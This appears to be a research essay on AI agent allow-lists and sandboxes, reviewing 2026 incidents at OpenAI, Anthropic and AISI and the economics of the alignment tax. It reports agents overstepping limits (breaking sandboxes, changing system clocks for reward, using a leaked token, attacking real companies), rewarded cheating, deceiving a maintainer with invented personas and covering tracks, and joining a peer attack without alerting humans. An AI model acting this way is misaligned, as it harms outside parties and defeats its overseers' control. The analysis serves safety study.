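OpenAI attributes this behavior partly to training. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. This was especially common when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it but couldn't set the time through its interface. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and received a reward.

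The best evidence for critics of strict lists is a training task from 8 May. OpenAI asked an agent to do an ordinary office task, completing a spreadsheet that referred to online documents, but blocked its internet access. The block made the task impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get around the block by reaching the internet through Artifactory, but failed.

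If training rewards attempts like this when they succeed, a model can learn from a badly fitted list to treat boundaries as obstacles, and it may keep the habit on tasks where the list fits. This version of the critics' argument is more worrying than the one about a single blocked agent, but developers can address it by checking that training tasks are possible and by not rewarding circumvention.

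Giving an agent internet access didn't reliably prevent workarounds. On 13 May, another agent in training, which had controlled internet access, couldn't find a file its task required. It kept searching with a Hugging Face user's login token that someone had left publicly exposed. The obstacle was the missing file, and internet access gave the agent more places to search without permission.

### What outside investigators concluded

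METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR agrees that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken through the intended flaw. Only 22% of tasks had gone unsolved by every model, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer also accepted answers that agents had found by other means.

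The agents generally knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw, and in the transcripts METR checked for this, no agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The second half of that excuse seems to have mattered a lot. Of 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR also had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. An agent could have several labels, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully. A few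 agents refused to take part. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

Peer influence explains how the attack spread better than it explains how the message board started. METR reports that an agent with an impossible task set up the main board to ask for ideas. But an impossible task was probably not enough to bring an agent there. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 that no model had solved. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group never joined, though many of those may have run out of budget first.

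METR's findings support OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do. They can't confirm where the behaviour came from, because OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to the week of the attack and METR didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents and announced them on 30 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

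All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. Each exercise had a fictional target, and the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open.

| Model | What it did | How it understood the situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated |
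| Claude Opus 4.7 | attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise | decided it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

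There was no network block for these models to get past, and the prompts didn't say which systems were in scope. At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

Anthropic has since revised that account, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the models showed two forms of misalignment: reasoning that was biased towards carrying on, and recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

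The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. When questioned later, the model was also more willing to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the risk more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

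The research model stopped without any such help, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

These incidents are a stronger argument against missing restrictions than against strict ones. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The prompt may have made things worse, because a model told that it has no internet access has a reason to assume that any website it reaches is fake. Companies should check that a restriction is in place before telling their agents about it.

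### A test with the internet on

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, giving each agent a security challenge to solve, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Most of these actions were connected to one sustained effort by a single agent.

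The agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

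AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would show what they were capable of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with its own incidents, where the access was a mistake. None of AISI's agents tried to break out of the sandbox, and they didn't need to, because they could already reach the people they targeted.

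AISI's agents did run into other people's restrictions. The maintainer's right to refuse a change is a kind of permission check, and the agent responded to resistance with more deception. Critics of strict allow-lists describe a similar reaction. But the refusal stopped the code, and nobody would suggest that the maintainer should have lacked the right to refuse.

Some faulty prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably do push models towards solutions that break the rules. But in some runs the agent did the same even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

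In October 2026 AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. AISI had described the evidence in its first report as mixed, and couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

### Testing the explanations against the cases

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
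| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction in force | no internet, apart from the package service | none in practice, although the prompt said there was no internet | internet open on purpose |
| Feasibility of the task | no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | at least two of the models couldn't reach the intended target | solvable, but faulty prompts led some agents to think otherwise |
| Safeguards switched off | filters against hacking, product instructions, automatic reviewer, monitoring of reasoning | filters against hacking | filters against hacking |
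| Training history | cheating and probing became more common during training | biased reasoning appeared in training but did not increase | mostly the same Mythos 5 as in one of Anthropic's incidents |
| Length of the run | up to several days | about 10 to 34 hours | misconduct between 25 and 28 July |

A network restriction isn't necessary for this kind of behaviour. Agents with open access deceived people and broke into companies, much as restricted agents did after breaking out.

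OpenAI and AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results come closest to a comparison of one model with and without a network block. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on Sol. In AISI's test, with the internet open, Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs. These figures can't show whether the block made Sol behave better or worse, because the first is a share of the attackers, the second is a share of the runs, and OpenAI hasn't published how many Sol agents it launched.

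Task feasibility fits the cases better. OpenAI's agents mostly had tasks that nobody had solved, and some of AISI's agents thought they had no legitimate solution. Axios reports that two of Anthropic's models turned to outside systems after failing to reach the fictional target. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had a workable solution, so impossible tasks can't explain every case. This explanation also overlaps with restriction, because a strict list can make a task impossible, as in OpenAI's spreadsheet example. In such a case, the critics are right that the list led to the attempted circumvention.

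How often an agent misbehaves seems to depend heavily on the model. AISI gave all seven models the same internet access, and its counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. Differences in training are a likely reason, but the models also differ in general ability, and a weaker model may not manage a sustained attack even if it is inclined to try.

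There is less agreement about which part of the training is responsible. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded cheating and that cheating had increased. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training transcripts, but its rate didn't rise during training and the company couldn't identify a single root cause. Reward hacking is therefore a well-supported part of the explanation for OpenAI's incident but a more speculative one for Mythos 5.

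All three organisations had switched safeguards off, which may explain why the incidents happened but can't explain how they differed. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products could cut this tendency to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Both results suggest that adding controls made harmful circumvention rarer, contrary to what critics of strict controls would expect.

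Anthropic's results with safeguards were more mixed. The judge in auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrongly concluded that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

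Long runs gave the agents more time to do harm. Of the three, only OpenAI measured this, and it found that agents with larger reasoning budgets probed their sandboxes more. None of the recorded runs was short, so the incidents can't show how much difference a strict time limit would make. Such a limit would at least have stopped an agent from spending days on a task that nobody could solve.

On this evidence, the network restriction was at most a secondary cause of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were persistent, their training had rewarded cheating, and many of them had tasks with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's restriction still failed, because the package service it approved also gave the agents a message board and a route to the internet. This supports the earlier point that an entry on an allow-list grants a capability.

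### Why incidents can't give a rate

The incidents give very different figures for how often restricted agents do this, probably mostly because Anthropic and AISI counted different things. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs, or 0.004%. AISI's involved 10 of 122, or 8.2%, which is nearly 2,000 times as high. AISI counted runs of one demanding test in which every agent had internet access. Anthropic searched a broad collection of security tests and hasn't said how many of those runs combined open internet access with a target the model couldn't reach.

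There is no usable total for OpenAI, because METR gives the number of agents launched only as tens of thousands and OpenAI withheld more exact figures. Even with an exact total, dividing the 700 attackers by it would be misleading, because they did not decide independently. The agents encouraged one another, and one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to attack. AISI's runs have a milder form of this problem, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

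The record is also selective, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and the organisation discloses it. According to Axios, two of the companies that Anthropic's models had broken into hadn't detected anything until Anthropic contacted them. Other cases presumably remain undetected, which would make the true rate higher. But nobody publishes an incident report when a blocked agent tells its user and stops. All the recorded cases also come from security tests in which the agents had orders to break into something. An agent that prepares invoices has no such orders and usually works with its safeguards on, so its rate could be far lower.

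## Whether the loss is an alignment tax, and who will pay it

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched some safeguards off for the tests that led to the 2026 incidents. People who use agents for ordinary work do the same when a safeguard gets in their way. They are therefore more likely to switch off an allow-list if it makes an agent much less useful, which is also the worry behind the idea of an alignment tax.

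Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano compared an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants with one that is as competent as possible, and called the difference "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes the worst case, in which aligning a system destroys all its performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and no system. It says the real tax is probably somewhere between that and zero.

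Strictly, the definition excludes allow-lists, because a list changes what an agent can reach but not what it tries to do. Many writers call the same idea a "safety tax", which suits allow-lists better, though the economic question is the same under either name.

### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind an early model trained to follow instructions, separates these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He defines each for a model that developers have trained to behave well, but an allow-list also imposes all three in some form.

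| Tax | Leike's definition | What an allow-list adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned one | tasks the agent can't finish, and longer routes to the others |
| Development | the effort and money spent on aligning the model | building the sandbox, then writing and updating the list |
| Time to deployment | the calendar time from a newly trained model to a sufficiently aligned one | a trial period before launch |

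Leike suggests expressing the performance tax as extra computing. If an aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to get back to its old score, the tax is T%. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. By the arithmetic of the first example it would be 30%, because the model writes three extra answers on those tasks.)

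This measure suits an agent that can use extra computing to build a way around a block, as many did in Boundary-Bench. It fails for a task that is blocked by design, because no amount of computing will get an agent into a folder that the operating system has closed. Measuring the performance tax of an allow-list therefore requires two figures, the share of tasks lost and the extra computing needed for the rest.

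Leike roughly guessed that the development tax on InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that tax did not depend on the model's size, and the upkeep of an allow-list probably doesn't either. That upkeep depends on how varied the agent's work is, and much of it falls on the company that uses the agent.

Delay was a large part of InstructGPT's alignment tax. The whole process took OpenAI about nine months the first time, though by late 2022 Leike thought three months was enough. An allow-list should take far less time to write. Most of its delays come later, when a job stops overnight because nobody is there to approve an address.

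### What training for good conduct has cost

Researchers have measured the performance tax of training since 2021, and the first results were fairly encouraging. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tested a very light intervention, a prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They compared models' scores with and without it. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes in the test's formatting moved scores by much more. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

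Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested one such method, the training that produced InstructGPT. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the first to score well with it. The resulting model was worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a text, completing everyday descriptions and translating French into English. Mixing in some of the original training text recovered most of the loss. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test but still trailed it on translation and two question-answering tests.

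The final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original with 175 billion, so the alignment tax was negative for someone who wanted an assistant.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that such training "inevitably" causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, advises against assuming that a loss is unavoidable, because the size of the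 trade-off depends on how researchers train and test the model.

The newer measurements mostly support *EvalSafetyGap*. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to improve models' conduct through their pretraining data. Average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 points. Knowledge and instruction-following barely changed, but the models sometimes did worse on reasoning tests.

Safety methods that leave the model itself unchanged can also lower its performance. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents behaved more safely if they had completed some ordinary tasks before they met a harmful request. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty such tasks raised the rate of safe behaviour from 44.1% to 72.5%. Its scores on two tool-use benchmarks changed little, from 64.0% to 65.5% and from 85.6% to 82.4%. When Sun and colleagues replaced the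 model's own replies to those tasks with stock phrases of agreement, it also became safer, but its tool-use scores fell from 66.0% to 53.0% and from 84.9% to 66.9%.

Researchers are still trying to lower the alignment tax on reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or other models fit the trained model badly, and recommends rewriting them to match how that model would reason. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes training on moderately difficult examples with rewards that a program can verify. The tax evidently persists, but neither paper suggests that its size is fixed.

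### A cost that the operator can remove

If training removes an ability from a model, every task that needs that ability suffers. An allow-list leaves the model's abilities intact and limits the agent only when a task requires something that isn't on the list. Blocking network access doesn't affect an agent that sorts files but makes one that books train tickets useless, so an average loss across the two would mislead both users.

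The operator can also remove an allow-list in a minute, so mistakes are easy to correct. A company that finds an address missing from the list can add it and run the job again, but if its model had become bad at using tools, it would have to wait for a new version or switch to another model.

But when an impatient user turns off an allow-list, the agent can do as much harm as before, whereas good conduct learned in training remains. Keeping the loss of usefulness small therefore matters even more for an allow-list than for training, because the person who bears that loss usually decides each day whether to keep the allow-list on.

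### Why a costly safeguard may protect nobody

The argument from competition has four premises:

1. A safeguard makes an agent slower, more expensive or less capable.
2. Some rivals or colleagues can do without it.
3. Customers and managers see finished work, but seldom see the accidents that a safeguard prevented.
4. Those who keep the safeguard fall behind, until they drop it or lose their customers to those who have.

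If the premises hold, the protection a safeguard gives depends on two things: the share of harm it stops when it is on, and the share of risky work done with it on. Suppose a strict list stops 95% of harmful actions but operators keep it on for only 30% of the work. It stops 28.5% of the harm. A looser list that stops 70% and stays on for 90% of the work stops 63%. (This assumes that the work is equally risky with and without the list. Operators with the most ambitious jobs may be the first to switch it off, which would make the strict list look worse still.)

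Leike gives the example of the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and more people adopted them, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. Customers can switch language models very easily, so he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

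Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 that employees found more usable is a closer fit. The decision did not require a rival to undercut Anthropic. As Leike observes, a less capable model is worth less to customers even without competition.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a model in which rivals divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. An allow-list fits this model only partly, since it costs little to buy and its main downside is lost work.

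The second premise varies most. Leike points out that an AI system doing alignment research isn't selling anything in a market, so a performance tax matters much less. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's budget, a tax of 1,000% raises that to only 11%. A laboratory can similarly accept a very strict list for a dangerous experiment if the delay is tolerable. A sales department whose competitors answer customers within a minute can tolerate much less delay.

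### How the tax may change as AI improves

A safeguard that people can afford today may become too expensive later. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. His tax is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, so it resembles Leike's development tax more than lost performance. At a 10% tax, $100 spent on making the technology more powerful requires $10 spent on making it safe.

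Some problems have a solution that keeps working with little further investment. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than they first had in mind. Other problems grow with the technology, as in computer security, where new infrastructure keeps creating new ways to attack. Many problems have both features. Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to start low, peak, and then settle at a long-term level once researchers have worked out how to make the technology safe. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to bear the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts, and the long-term level.

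In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) he applies this to existential risk from AI. He expects a low tax for systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning, because such systems would have few ways to threaten humanity. He expects the tax to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI somewhat exceeds human ability. By then AI may have automated the research that makes systems more powerful, but not yet the research that makes them safe, partly because progress in capability is easier to measure. He expects better theory and practice to lower the tax again for much stronger systems. AI might also help by making it easier for people to coordinate, if it does so before the peak. He says he isn't very confident in any of this.

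An allow-list seems to combine his two kinds of problem. A company can use a well-tested sandbox for years, but the list's entries need continual work, because a more capable agent can find more uses for every service it can reach, and somebody has to narrow the permissions to match.

### Safeguards that pay for themselves

According to the EA Forum, a discussion site, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: get people to bear it, or reduce it. The most attractive reply to the competition argument is that some safeguards have a net benefit.

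Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Suppose an agent completes 80 tasks a day, each worth $10, while someone spends three hours approving its commands at $60 an hour. With an allow-list, the agent completes only 70 tasks, but the approvals take half an hour. The company loses $100 of work a day and saves $150 of supervision, so it has a commercial reason to keep the list.

If the supervisor had been approving everything without reading it, though, the list would not save those three hours and would only add a cost of $100 a day. The reply works for careful companies, but it is least convincing for users who have already stopped supervising, and they most need a boundary.

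A narrower reply is to impose the tax only where it improves safety most. Gooen (2026), in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, calculates that making the riskiest 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive adds about 10% to the total cost. Companies already let only a few trusted employees access their bank accounts and require everyone else to make a request. A company could similarly give agents a strict allow-list for work on the customer database and a looser one for work on draft documents.

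This depends on identifying the risky actions in advance. If the company has to treat 1% of actions this way to be confident of including the dangerous ones, the bill almost doubles. Anyone sorting actions by danger would probably have rated the package service in OpenAI's test environment as low-risk.

### Who bears the cost of an incident

Going without a safeguard can also cause losses and delays. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to shut down a research model and change its test environment. A company that counts such losses may find an allow-list worth keeping even if it makes agents less useful.

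Whether a company will keep an allow-list depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose an incident would do $2 million of damage, and the list lowers the chance of one from 3% to 1% a year. It then prevents an average of $40,000 of damage a year. If it costs $20,000 a year in lost work, it is worth having. But if three-quarters of the damage would fall on customers and strangers, the company saves only $10,000 and loses $20,000 of work. Herley made the same point about bank customers and passwords. The company is more likely to keep the list if the people it harms can make it pay for the damage.

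The law could do that through liability or by requiring every company to use some kind of boundary. Leike's version of the competition argument explicitly assumes that nobody enforces universal standards, so a rule that binds all competitors would remove the second premise. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to cover agents without a sandbox, and large customers could make a sandbox a condition of a contract. Within a single company, managing the settings centrally has this effect among colleagues, except for those who move the work to a personal machine.

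A rule of this kind would be harder to write for allow-lists than for, say, seat belts. Any company could comply with a list so broad that it blocks nothing important, and an inspector could learn very little from the number of entries. A common list would also burden some firms more than others. A firm that processes invoices might hardly notice it, while a competitor whose agents do research on the open web could lose much of its business. Rules about results, such as keeping customer records from reaching outsiders, would spread the burden more fairly but would be harder to inspect.

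### The cost of not deploying

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, not deploying them means giving up more, until the case for adoption is much stronger than the case against it, "as long as products can be made safe". This seems at first to favour loose lists. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the premise that more capable agents are worth more is hard to dispute.

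The final condition makes this an argument for containment. If a product is safe enough to use only because of a boundary, the boundary's value includes all the work the agent does inside it. Even an agent limited by a strict list may be better than no agent at all.

Compared with a slightly longer list, it may not be. Each task that a list blocks is a small case of not deploying, and it costs more as the agent gets better. A list is worth its price when

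reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > value of all the agent's work × share of that value lost

Anthropic's article says that the value of the work and the potential damage are both growing. If both double, whichever was larger is still larger, so greater capability alone doesn't favour stricter or looser lists. But it does make mistakes in the list more harmful, because leaving out a needed address blocks more valuable work and including a needless one exposes the company to more damage.
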